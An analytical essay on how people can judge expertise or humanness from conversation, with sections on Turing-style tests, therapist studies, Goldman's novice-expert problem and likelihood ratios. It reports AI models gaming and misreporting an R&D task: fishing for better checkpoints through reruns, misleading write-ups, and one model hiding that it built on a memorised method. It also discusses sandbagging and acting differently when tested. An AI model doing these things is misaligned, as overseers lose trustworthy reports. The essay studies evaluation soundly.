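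A resident can estimate such percentages by polling people first, as French advises, and trying the questions on the machine, as French and Labiouse advise. A model may answer the same question differently on different days, so the resident should ask it several times before concluding that it can't answer. The resident should also practice on the model they expect to meet, with web search switched on if the pretender will have it.

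Even a well-tested question soon stops being useful. French, in *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, describes pressing the palms together with the middle fingers folded down, then opening and closing each pair of opposing fingers in turn. Anyone who tries it notices that the ring fingers barely separate. French asked whether a computer without a body could ever report this. Once the explanation is in print, any machine that has read it can repeat it. Turney had already anticipated this problem in 2001, and checked that his program's rarer hits did not come from pages discussing French's examples. The chip shop question has the same weakness, since a rejected applicant can post it online the same evening.

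### Knowing a town and having been there

A machine could answer every local question correctly without ever having been in the town. That may not matter if the resident wants somebody who can tell visitors where to park, but it does matter if the group is for neighbours.

The same problem arises with people. A woman whose parents left the town before she was born may know its stories better than a man who moved there last spring, because people pass on local facts in conversation as well as in writing. French's questions would not reliably distinguish her from a former resident. The man might fail the flood question even though he lives there, so a wrong answer doesn't show that somebody has never been to a place.

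Questions about sights, sounds and feelings, which might be expected to reveal who had been to a place, made no difference in the 14 Finnish cases. In an earlier test among rock climbers, however, a model fluent in slang and facts could not talk convincingly about fear, according to Segersven and Henttonen. It is hard to check whether a vivid answer comes from experience. If the stranger says that the market square smells of fried onions on Saturdays, the resident can confirm that it does, but the stranger may have got that detail from a travel blog.

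Questions about the present are harder to prepare for. The resident could ask what is parked outside the library right now, then go and look. If no public webcam points at the library, a right answer would be good evidence that the stranger, or somebody helping the stranger, can see it. It would not be evidence of where the stranger grew up. To test that, the resident would have to ask about something both of them could remember only from being there, and be confident that nobody else who was there has ever passed it on.

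## Whether a conversation can confirm expertise

The resident may have good reason to care whether a stranger remembers the town or has only read about it. A hospital choosing an AI system to help with heart patients needs to find out whether the system can do what a cardiologist does, and it makes no difference if the system learned this from text. But the managers who decide may know hardly any cardiology.

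A conversation can give judges talk that sounds like a cardiologist's, answers that somebody can check, and work, such as a treatment plan, that somebody can test outside the chat. Expert-sounding talk can confirm that the system is fluent in the field's language. A correct answer to a hard question confirms that the system could solve that problem, and work that passes a test confirms that it could do that job. Calling the system an expert claims more, because expertise also covers problems that nobody has tried on it yet.

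### Couple therapy in a single reply

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with 13 professionals, most of them clinical psychologists. The professionals, who knew they were competing against ChatGPT, wrote replies to 18 short vignettes about couples' problems. Each half of the group voted for the best replies by the other half, and the researchers picked the best of several replies by ChatGPT 4.0. A panel of 830 people in the United States then read one of the two selected replies to each vignette, chosen at random, rated it, and guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it.

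Participants correctly identified 56.1 per cent of the therapists' replies and 51.2 per cent of ChatGPT's. With "therapist" as the positive answer, these rates give a sensitivity (d') of 0.18 and a bias (c) of −0.06. The participants could hardly tell the two apart and barely favoured either answer.

The five-point gap in favour of recognition depends heavily on the vignettes. Participants identified the therapist's reply 78 per cent of the time for one vignette and 33 per cent for another. In 8 of the 18 vignettes, they identified ChatGPT's reply more often than the therapist's. If the vignettes are treated as a sample of the problems couples might bring, the true gap could plausibly be from about −3 to 13 points. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that lay readers are better at confirming a therapist than at ruling one out.

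Participants also preferred ChatGPT's replies, giving them 27.7 on average against 26.1 for the therapists' on a scale from 5 to 35. Their guesses about the author went with a larger difference:

| Written by | Average rating when taken for a therapist's | Average rating when taken for ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| A therapist | 28.8 | 22.7 |

Hatch and colleagues suspect that participants were prejudiced against ChatGPT as a therapist. But participants rated each reply before guessing who wrote it, so they may instead have assumed that therapists wrote the replies they liked. A judge who reasons that way will mistake any person or machine that writes pleasantly enough for an expert.

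This is weak evidence about skill at therapy. No couple received the replies, and nobody could respond to them. A therapist has to notice what the partners leave out and change approach when a remark upsets one of them. Trials of online programmes for couples, some of which Hatch and colleagues cite, measure whether the couples become more satisfied with their relationships. The panel could only judge whether a paragraph sounded caring and was something a good therapist would say, and fewer than one in five panellists had ever been to couple therapy.

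ChatGPT also had help from its prompt, which defined several of the qualities the panel would rate and included an instruction to optimise them. Neither ChatGPT nor the therapists had a length limit, but ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long. When Hatch and colleagues scored the replies with software and controlled for length and parts of speech, ChatGPT's advantages in empathy and connection were no longer reliable, although 36 replies are too few to be conclusive.

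A more basic problem is that every human writer in the experiment was a trained professional. If an untrained person with a kind manner could have written a paragraph that rated just as highly, the ratings measured something that requires neither training nor expertise.

### Judges who know the field

The evidence so far suggests that specialists who only read a conversation are little better than the public at seeing through fluent talk. Hatch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which five relationship therapists assessed a session without knowing that an AI had conducted it. They rated its therapeutic skills highly, and only two of them guessed that it was an AI, though a sample of five is too small to show much. In another study they cite, three licensed healthcare professionals compared a chatbot's answers with those that physicians had posted on a public forum, and preferred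 the chatbot's 78.6 per cent of the time.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, asked 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers written by therapists and language models. Nearly half of the therapists had more than ten years' experience. The researchers took 90 questions from a website where licensed therapists reply to the public, and gave the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama without special instructions. Each judge read three questions, with a therapist's answer and a model's answer to each. After the judges had rated the answers, the researchers mentioned AI for the first time and asked how likely it was that a language model had written each one.

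Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more encouraging and more respectful, but neither was particularly good at identifying which answers came from models. In Hatch and colleagues' experiment, laypeople misidentified 44 per cent of therapists' replies and 49 per cent of ChatGPT's. The 23 therapists gave only about 138 verdicts in total, so chance alone could shift their share of correct verdicts by about 8 percentage points either way. Therapists could be somewhat better than laypeople at this, and an experiment of this size might not detect it.

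The judges didn't treat a good answer as proof of a good therapist. About three quarters said they would still rather take their own troubles to a human therapist than to a language model. The therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information, often because they feared incorrect or harmful advice. Three pleasant answers do little to remove that fear, because it concerns what the models might say at other times.

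None of these judges could ask questions. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) describes a pilot study in which rock climbers asked whatever they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of climbing talk, but it could not talk convincingly about fear and failed when the questions turned to experience, above all to what climbing is like for the body.

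The climbers found a weakness that readers of a prepared answer would probably have missed, but it is less clear what this shows about the model's expertise. Someone who can't describe hanging from a ledge by the fingertips may still know which knot is safe. A newer model might describe fear perfectly and still be unable to climb. At best, the climbers' questions can confirm interactional expertise, the ability to talk as climbers do, but not contributory expertise, which has to be shown by climbing.

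The gap between talking and doing is smaller in other fields. A mathematician's finished work is text. Much of a therapist's work is conversation, although its success depends on what happens to the client afterwards. A cardiologist does some work in words, such as taking a history or choosing a drug, and some with a catheter. How much expertise a chat could confirm therefore depends on how much of the field's work can be done in one. A chat could confirm very little of a rock climber's expertise but nearly all of a mathematician's, provided that somebody can judge whether the mathematics is right.

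### How a novice can choose an expert

The hospital's managers face a problem that Plato raised in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats it as a practical question for a novice who has to choose between two supposed experts who disagree. The novice has no reliable opinions about the field and no time to become an expert.

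Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it but may be wrong about the main questions. A chat can reveal the weaker kind more easily, because a system that has learned a field's literature can report who believes what. A judge can't tell from a fluent report whether the speaker's own conclusions are true.

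Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other people's appraisals of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A chat supplies many arguments, but most of their premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice also cannot easily tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion. If a system recommends a drug because of its effect on the heart's rhythm, a manager may not know whether the drug has that effect or why it matters.

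The novice can still watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign that the first has greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. In a footnote, he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay highly for it. Quickness and smoothness are almost worthless as signs of expertise in a chatbot, which answers in seconds whether it is right or wrong. The hospital could arrange a debate between the system and one of its own cardiologists, but it could instead ask the cardiologist directly.

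Agreement is worth less than it seems if the experts got their opinions from one another. Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio. For two experts who both believe a claim, the ratio is a product:

[P(first believes it, if true) / P(first believes it, if false)] × [P(second agrees with first, if true) / P(second agrees with first, if false)]

Suppose the first expert believes 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Her belief in a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. If a second expert with the same record independently believes it too, the multiplier rises to 16. If he simply follows her, he always agrees, so his agreement adds no evidence and the multiplier stays at 4. It also stays at 4 if he agrees with her only 40 per cent of the time, as long as he does so equally often when she is right and when she is wrong. If he agrees with her on 90 per cent of the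 true claims she believes but only 60 per cent of the false ones, his agreement multiplies the odds by a further 1.5, which brings the multiplier to 6.

Asking the same model the same question twice is close to the case of the follower, because whatever caused an error the first time may well cause it again. Two models that learned from much of the same text may also share mistakes. Their agreement is still some evidence if one of them would have caught some of the other's errors, but a manager can't tell from their agreement whether that is true.

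A chat can supply only claims about the other kinds of evidence. A system can say that it has passed a medical examination, but somebody has to check with the body that set it. Interests also need to be checked outside the chat. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies had paid for. Talking to the researchers would not have shown this as clearly as knowing who paid them. *Correction* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) disclosed, six months after the ChatGPT experiment, that the experiment's first author owns a business offering therapy. The business did not fund the study, and it is hard to say which result would have suited it better, but readers could not have learned of it from the replies.

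Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because anybody may later be able to assess a claim that only an expert can assess now. His example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Few people could judge the prediction when he wrote, but anyone there on that day will be able to. Similarly, a novice who cannot say what is wrong with an air-conditioning system can tell whether a repair has made the room cool.

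Expertise is harder to confirm in medicine, because many patients get better without treatment. Goldman therefore adds that the novice should see the treated system recover faster than untreated ones. This requires comparing many cases. A juror cannot collect such a record during a trial, as Goldman points out, but a hospital can collect one before it buys anything.

### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

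A good local question needed an answer that the resident already knew. Some questions let a judge do without that, because checking a solution takes much less skill than finding it. In 1876, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not prime, but he could not say which smaller numbers divide it. In 1903, Frank Nelson Cole gave the answer:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

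Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that Cole was right, without having any idea how he found the two factors.

Most mathematical results are harder to check by hand, because a layperson can't follow the proof. A proof checker removes much of this difficulty. It is a program that goes through a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. When an AI system proves something that nobody had proved before and supplies the proof in this form, a layperson can run the checker and confirm that the system succeeded, without understanding the proof, trusting the system's manner or knowing which mathematicians to believe.

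A specialist still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement, not that the statement means what people think it means. A badly written definition can turn a famous problem into a trivial one. But the statement and definitions may take up only a page, even when the proof takes up hundreds.

A correct solution shows problem-solving ability only if the system worked it out itself. Cole's factors are now all over the internet, so a chatbot that recites them has shown only that it can remember or look things up. If a problem was still unsolved, the system had no solution to copy. A judge can also make new problems, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking the system to find them from the product. If the system uses an ordinary program to do this, the judge has confirmed what the system can do with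 that program, which may be all a customer wants to know.

Luck is easy to rule out when there are enough possible answers. Someone who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions will get them all right about once in 1,000 attempts, and nobody names a nine-digit factor by guessing. Goldman makes the same point about the first engineers to land a spacecraft on the Moon, who had to find a series of steps that worked from indefinitely many possibilities. Solving such a problem is a sign of expertise because pretenders cannot do it by bluffing, but failing may mean only that the problem was too hard for most experts as well.

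Few questions in cardiology are like factoring. A manager can check the usual dose of a drug in a reference book, but a pretender can look it up in the same book. As with the resident's local questions, the judge needs an answer that the pretender can't find. The hospital could get such answers from the old files of patients whose surgeons later confirmed what was wrong. It could remove the final diagnosis from each file, give the rest to the system, and compare the system's diagnoses with the ones it held back. The manager could count the matches without knowing any cardiology. In Goldman's terms, the diagnosis was esoteric when the patient came in and became something anyone could check after the operation.

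This works only if the files have never been public and the person who prepares them leaves no hints. If a file mentions the operation the patient later had, a layperson could guess the diagnosis too.

### Testing the work and reading about it

Some work can be judged only by using it. For example, engineers compete to write faster kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics chips. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an AI method called TTT-Discover produced a version of one kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, that was more than 15 per cent better than the best human versions. Anyone with the right chip can time two kernels and check whether their outputs agree, and the result doesn't depend on what the AI system says about its method.

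The engineers who had set the task also looked at the code and called it "legit". They noted that its strategy resembled that of the best human entrants, "but executed better". They could not have learned this from the timings, which can confirm only that somebody improved the program. A similar gain can come from carefully refining known tricks or from a new idea, and it takes a specialist to say what kind of ability the improvement required. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives a human example of a new idea, a training method called Muon, which cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21 per cent.

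Research reports are different, because the reader sees a description of the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the description and the work differed considerably. Epoch gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a new way to improve a language model after its main training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Humans had invented SDPO recently, and neither model had seen it.

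On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If such a method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. The models' records show that they recognised this. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing some of its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned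 the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted its own.

Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or resembled existing work. Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reader looking for false statements, as judges do in lie-detection experiments, might have found none. Epoch discovered the problem by examining the runs and the models' reasoning.

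GPT-6 Astra, one of the newer models, got the highest score, but it had evidently learned about SDPO in training. It searched for the name in the code it was given and built its method on a partial copy. It did not mention this in its account. The score was real, but it was mostly evidence of memory, as reciting Cole's factors would be. Even with this knowledge, the newer models did not match the original result, so Epoch also learned something about their ability to carry out an idea.

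The kernel and the training method were both runnable programs, so the difference in how easily people could judge them came from the tests. Timing a kernel again takes moments, while testing a training method again takes many hours of computing. The training method's scores also vary by chance, and the models decided how many runs to make and which to report. Someone who wants to confirm such work should fix the number of runs in advance and carry out the last ones independently. The hospital will have the same problem if it lets a company choose which of its system's diagnoses to present.

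### How far one success extends

Suppose the system correctly diagnoses a difficult heart condition from one of the sealed files. If a young doctor did this, the managers would reasonably infer that the doctor knew much more cardiology, because people who can recognise a rare condition have nearly always learned the common ones first. A viva voce examiner relies on this too, since a few questions can stand for a whole course only if candidates who can answer them can usually answer the rest. These inferences rest on long experience of human students, but AI systems may have learned things in a different order and have gaps in different places.

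Recent tests by Epoch suggest that success on one kind of task is an uncertain guide to success on others. Epoch gave AI models some of its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards it uses for people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

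Hong and colleagues give several reasons for such gaps. Benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for a particular test, much as schools coach pupils for college entrance exams, and many benchmarks are designed to compare new models with old ones rather than with people. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly notes that AI agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that much research is more open-ended. A layperson can be surest of the result on problems that are easy to check, but AI systems may also do best on those problems, so a record made up of them may overstate the system's ability.

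To confirm breadth, the hospital has to choose cases from the whole range it expects the system to handle, without letting the company pick them. Suppose the system is very bad at one kind of case that makes up a tenth of the total. Ten cases drawn at random will include none of that kind about 35 per cent of the time. The hospital needs 29 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the dangerous gap affects one patient in a hundred, it needs about 300 cases for the same chance, or a deliberate search for rare conditions.

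Confirming reliability also takes repeated tests. A system that gets half its cases right will get four in a row right one time in sixteen, so a company that gives enough four-case demonstrations can expect some to be perfect. The hospital needs 59 successes without a failure to rule out a success rate below 95 per cent at the usual level of confidence. These should be different cases, because giving the same right answer to the same question 59 times shows only that the system is consistent.

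The best-known measure of progress in AI agents uses a much lower standard of reliability. The research group METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts this at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 2026. That is an enormous increase, but people would not usually call an employee reliable if they failed at half of such tasks.

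How much a system's unreliability matters depends on whether its users can spot the failures. A mathematician with a proof checker can use a system that is right half the time, because the checker rejects the wrong proofs. The same rate would be dangerous in a system that advises doctors on heart patients if the doctors can't tell which answers are wrong. The hospital therefore needs the most evidence of reliability for tasks where individual answers are hardest to check.

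## What a yes or a no is worth as evidence

Suppose the hospital's cardiologists chat with a series of candidates and accept 90 per cent of the real cardiologists. If they also accept 90 per cent of the people who know no cardiology, a yes is no evidence that a candidate is a cardiologist. If they accept only 9 per cent of those people, a real cardiologist is ten times as likely to get a yes as someone who knows no cardiology.

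### Odds before and after a verdict

The likelihood ratio of a verdict is the number of times more often judges return it for one kind of party than for the other. For a yes, it is

recognition rate / false-alarm rate

For a no, which favours the party being a pretender, it is

rejection rate / (1 − recognition rate)

A verdict with a ratio of 1 is worthless, and a larger ratio means stronger evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

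odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The odds that somebody is a holder are the share of holders divided by the share of pretenders. If 20 per cent of candidates are holders, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one turns them back into a probability. After a verdict, this probability is the predictive value, the chance that the verdict is right.

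Doctors interpret medical tests in the same way. In *Likelihood ratios*, Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) work through a test for a form of glaucoma that affects about 2.5 per cent of people over 40 in southern India. The test flags about 60 per cent of people who have the disease and 3 per cent of people who don't, so a positive result has a ratio of 20. They call a ratio above 10 large and one between 1 and 2 minimal. Yet a positive result on this test raises the probability of disease only to about 34 per cent. (Parikh and colleagues round the odds and get 38.)

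By that standard, most verdicts in conversation tests are minimal evidence. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), a recent medical example, participants read dialogues in which either a person or an AI program played the patient. They recognised 81 per cent of the human patients and rejected 42 per cent of the artificial ones. Some participants received a hint, which raised the share of artificial patients they rejected from 32 to 52 per cent and their overall accuracy from 55 to 68 per cent. If participants saw equal numbers of human and artificial patients, these figures imply that they recognised about 78 per cent of the human patients without the hint and 85 per cent with it. The table shows the ratios calculated from these and earlier rates.

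| Test | Pretenders | Ratio of a yes | Ratio of a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?* | Various bots, 2023 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* | ELIZA | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Its replication with students | GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, no hint | AI patients | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| The same, with hint | AI patients | 1.8 | 3.4 |
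| Arsal and colleagues, all judges | Blind and sighted people | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In *Human or Not?*, players judged 73 per cent of people and 40 per cent of bots to be human, which gives a "human" verdict a ratio of about 1.8. They judged 60 per cent of bots and 27 per cent of people to be bots, which gives a "bot" verdict a ratio of about 2.2. A "bot" verdict was the stronger evidence, even though players recognised people more often than they caught bots. But a little over three partners in five were human, so the odds that a partner was human were 1.6 to 1 before any verdict. A "human" verdict raised them to 2.9 to 1 and was right about 75 per cent of the time, while a "bot" verdict was right about 58 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of people and bots, the figures would have been 65 and 69 per cent.

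When a judge leans towards yes, each yes is weaker evidence and each no is stronger. Judge A accepts 80 per cent of holders and 50 per cent of pretenders, so A's yes has a ratio of 1.6 and A's no has a ratio of 2.5. Judge B has the same ability but is stricter, so B's yes has a ratio of 2.5 and B's no has a ratio of 1.6. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants a yes to be strong evidence, even though B recognises far fewer holders.

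Confidence ratings add information to a yes or no. The third judge in that example said "surely a holder" to 50 holders and 20 pretenders in every 100, a ratio of 2.5. For "probably a holder", the numbers were 16 and 14, a ratio of 1.1. Recording both answers as yes would treat a near-guess as a firm opinion.

The base rate can also change while judges stay the same. In UC San Diego's statement, Bergen notes that many people would like to use bots to persuade others to vote for their party or reveal their social security numbers. These people can decide how many bots to send. Suppose 900 people and 100 bots write to members of a website, and a "human" verdict has a ratio of 1.8. A correspondent whom a member judges human then has a 94 per cent chance of being human. If the number of bots rises to 9,000, that chance falls to 15 per cent.

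### Nine judges who agree

Suppose the residents of the small town judge strangers about as well as Arsal and colleagues' judges, who accepted about 72 per cent of genuine accounts and 51 per cent of pretended ones, and that 20 per cent of the strangers who claim to be local really are. A yes from one resident multiplies the odds that a stranger is local by 1.4, from 0.25 to 0.35, which raises the probability from 20 to 26 per cent. A no instead lowers it from 20 to about 12 per cent.

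The ratios of independent verdicts multiply. Verdicts are independent if, among holders and among pretenders taken separately, one judge's yes does not make another judge's yes more likely. Eight independent yeses have a combined ratio of only 16, but nine have a ratio of more than 20, which makes the probability that the stranger is local about 85 per cent.

However, even a real local would get nine yeses in a row only about one time in 20. A mixed result is much more likely, and each no cancels more than one yes. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 32 residents, split 23 to 9 in the stranger's favour.

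The strength of the evidence also depends on how the company or person presenting the verdicts chose them. Four unanimous yeses from independent judges have a ratio of about 4. But suppose a company puts its system before 20 panels of four judges and publishes only a unanimous one. With the rates above, about 75 per cent of pretenders would get at least one unanimous panel, and so would nearly every holder, so the published panel has a ratio of only about 1.3. A customer who doesn't know about the other panels will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

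### When judges share a misleading cue

Suppose all nine residents look only for local slang and say yes whenever they see it. They will always agree, so the second to ninth verdicts add nothing, and nine yeses are still worth only 1.4. The same is true of Goldman's expert who simply follows another, except that the residents needn't have met, as long as they share the same idea of how a local writes.

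If a pretender can imitate the cue that judges rely on, adding judges can make the result worse. In Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* found that verdicts based on colloquial Finnish were right twice and wrong 15 times. Each judge was choosing between one person and one machine, so every wrong verdict mistook the machine for the person. A large panel of judges relying on this cue would almost certainly make the same mistake, and its near-unanimity would look like strong evidence.

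Players of *Human or Not?* made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In about 26,000 conversations where somebody commented on spelling, players identified bots only 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall. Some bots had instructions to make spelling mistakes. Players did better, at 68 per cent, in 2,500 conversations about geopolitical conflicts. The designers did not publish matching rates for human partners, so readers cannot calculate how strong a verdict was as evidence in either case. A topic that only made players more likely to say "bot" would also have raised the share of bots they caught.

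Arsal and colleagues' data show how much this kind of dependence can matter. In their statistical model, some accounts can be more convincing than others to all judges, and these differences were large. An unusually convincing pretended account would get a yes from about 66 per cent of judges, and an unusually unconvincing genuine one from only 58 per cent. Adding judges only measures more precisely how convincing an account is. The model implies that even a panel of unlimited size, using the best possible cut-off, would classify only about 76 per cent of the accounts correctly, and that a yes from it would have a ratio of about 3 rather than 20.

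The residents' combined verdicts can be stronger evidence if each resident talks to the stranger separately, asks different questions and gives a verdict before hearing the others'. Asking for reasons also helps, because if nine residents say yes and all mention the slang, their verdicts should count for little more than one.

### Ratios measured on other pretenders

A likelihood ratio depends on which machine the judges faced. In the 2024 Turing test, a "human" verdict had a ratio of 3.0 against ELIZA and 1.2 against GPT-4. Among the students who met GPT-4o, the ratio was 0.9, so a "human" verdict was very slight evidence that the witness was a machine. Medical tests have the same limitation. Parikh and colleagues point out that a test catches a smaller share of early cases than of advanced ones, so the published rates may not apply to a particular patient.

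The ratio of 1.4 in Arsal and colleagues' experiment comes from people who pretended to be blind or sighted without preparation. It can't be applied to a chatbot that claims to be local, because people and machines make different mistakes. A human outsider may not know the slang but can describe what it is like to stand in a cold market square. A machine may do well at both, or only at the slang. The ratio for machines could be lower or higher than 1.4, and finding out requires measuring it on machines.

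A high ratio can also mislead because it compares only two possibilities. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, discusses an example about swans. Seeing one white swan is possible if 90 per cent of swans are white and impossible if all are black, so the ratio between these two hypotheses is infinite. But one white swan barely tests the claim of 90 per cent, because it fits 30 or 60 per cent too. Similarly, a cardiologist's answers may be 20 times as common among cardiologists as among laypeople, but no more common among cardiologists than among systems that have read the same textbooks. If the hospital has compared only cardiologists with laypeople, it has left out these systems, which are the most important alternative.

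### When judges could not tell

Companies and researchers sometimes report that judges "could not tell" a machine from a person, usually because a statistical test found no significant difference between the judges' accuracy and guessing. Such a result doesn't show that the judges were guessing. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the test assumes there is no effect and measures how surprising the data would then be. Unsurprising data can't confirm the assumption, because they may be just as unsurprising if there is an effect. According to Halsey, about half of scientific papers nevertheless report non-significant results as showing no effect. Even judges who are guessing may be missing information that is in the text, as people often did with GPT-5's answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

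Jones and Bergen's judges picked LLaMa with a persona as the human about as often as they picked the real person. That could have happened because the judges weren't paying attention or the real people behaved strangely. But judges in the same experiment picked the person over ELIZA 77 per cent of the time, so the test could reveal a difference. However, the comparison with ELIZA checks only for large differences. Judges who catch ELIZA may still miss subtle signs that a more practised judge would notice, so a better set of checks would include several machines of increasing quality.

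To show that judges are close to guessing, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Halsey's example compares the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting. A biologist who regards a difference of less than 10 beats per minute as unimportant has to reject both the hypothesis that the difference is above 10 and the hypothesis that it is below −10. The biologist does this by checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10.

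The Finnish experiment would fail an equivalence test that counted anything between 40 and 60 per cent correct as close enough to guessing. If undecided verdicts count as half right, the judges scored 51 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from about 38 to 65 per cent. The interval includes 50 per cent, so the experiment can't show that the judges differed from guessing. It also extends past both limits, so the experiment can't show that they were close to guessing. The experiment had 36 games, but it would have needed more than 200 to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the test if the judges really were guessing.

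Halsey also describes comparing two exact hypotheses with a likelihood ratio. Of the 33 definite Finnish verdicts, 17 were right. That result is about 5 times more likely if judges are guessing than if they are right two times in three, but only 1.6 times more likely than if they are right 60 per cent of the time. The statistician Richard Royall proposed treating a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong, and both of these ratios are below 8.

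### What a severe test requires

The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes a more general standard, on which data are good evidence for a claim only if they fit it and would probably have fitted it less well if it were false. She calls the second condition severity. According to *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023), which applies the idea to negative results, a moderate p-value (the measure behind significance tests) is evidence that an effect of a certain size is absent only if an effect of that size would probably have produced a smaller p-value.

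For Finland, the strength of the evidence depends on which rate is being ruled out. If the judges' true rate were two in three, they would have had about a 95 per cent chance of getting more than 17 of the 33 verdicts right, so the result is good evidence that their true rate is lower. That chance falls to about 80 per cent for a true rate of 60 per cent, and to about 60 per cent for a true rate of 55 per cent. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the true rate is below 60 per cent, and weaker still that it is below 55 per cent.

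If judges could pick the person two times in three, an experiment of this size would fail to detect that ability more than 40 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the figure of 95 per cent, because the first figure counts every result short of statistical significance, including those that nearly reach it. In the actual experiment, judges picked the person almost exactly half the time, and judges with that much ability would seldom do so badly.

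These figures account only for chance, not for the lack of a weak machine in the Finnish experiment or the possibility that more experienced judges might have chosen better questions. Mayo notes that such calculations depend on a statistical model whose assumptions need separate checks.

*The Certainty Bound* (2026) turns part of Mayo's idea into a single number by dividing the chance that a test detects a real effect by the chance that it signals one that isn't there. This is the likelihood ratio of a yes. An experiment that detects 80 per cent of real effects and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect has a ratio of 16, far above that of any judge in the table. Yet if fewer than one in 17 of the effects tested in such experiments are real, most of their positive results will be false. *The Certainty Bound* calls the ratio only "severity-like" because Mayo also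 asks which particular error the test could have found.

Mayo and many Bayesian statisticians disagree about whether a method's error rates should still matter after the data have been collected. The Bayesians she criticises hold that the likelihood ratio contains all the evidence, so it makes no difference whether researchers chose a hypothesis before or after seeing the results. Mayo replies that someone who can choose afterwards will nearly always find a hypothesis that fits. The dispute matters less for judges' verdicts, because the likelihood ratios here are calculated from error rates. In the case of the 20 panels, both sides could also agree that the customer needs to know how likely a pretender was to end up with a unanimous panel to publish.

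### Showing that something is absent

An AI system may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because the test didn't bring the ability out. Prompting alone can change the result. Someone who had only seen GPT-4.5 tested without its persona prompt could have concluded that it was unable to pass.

Failure can also reflect a lack of effort. The *Human or Not?* players who imitated bots for fun could have seemed human if they had wanted to. An AI system might also hold back, or its developers might give it too little time or too few attempts. If a system can recognise a test, it may behave differently in the test than in ordinary use, so good behaviour in the test would not show how it behaves elsewhere.

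For most traits in conversation tests, the candidate wants to be accepted, so one that fails was at least trying to pass. Harmful traits reverse this. A company that wants to release a system has to show that it won't, for example, help someone make a poison or deceive its users. If a yes means that the system can help make a poison, the company hopes for a no, and a system with that ability might do best by pretending to lack it.

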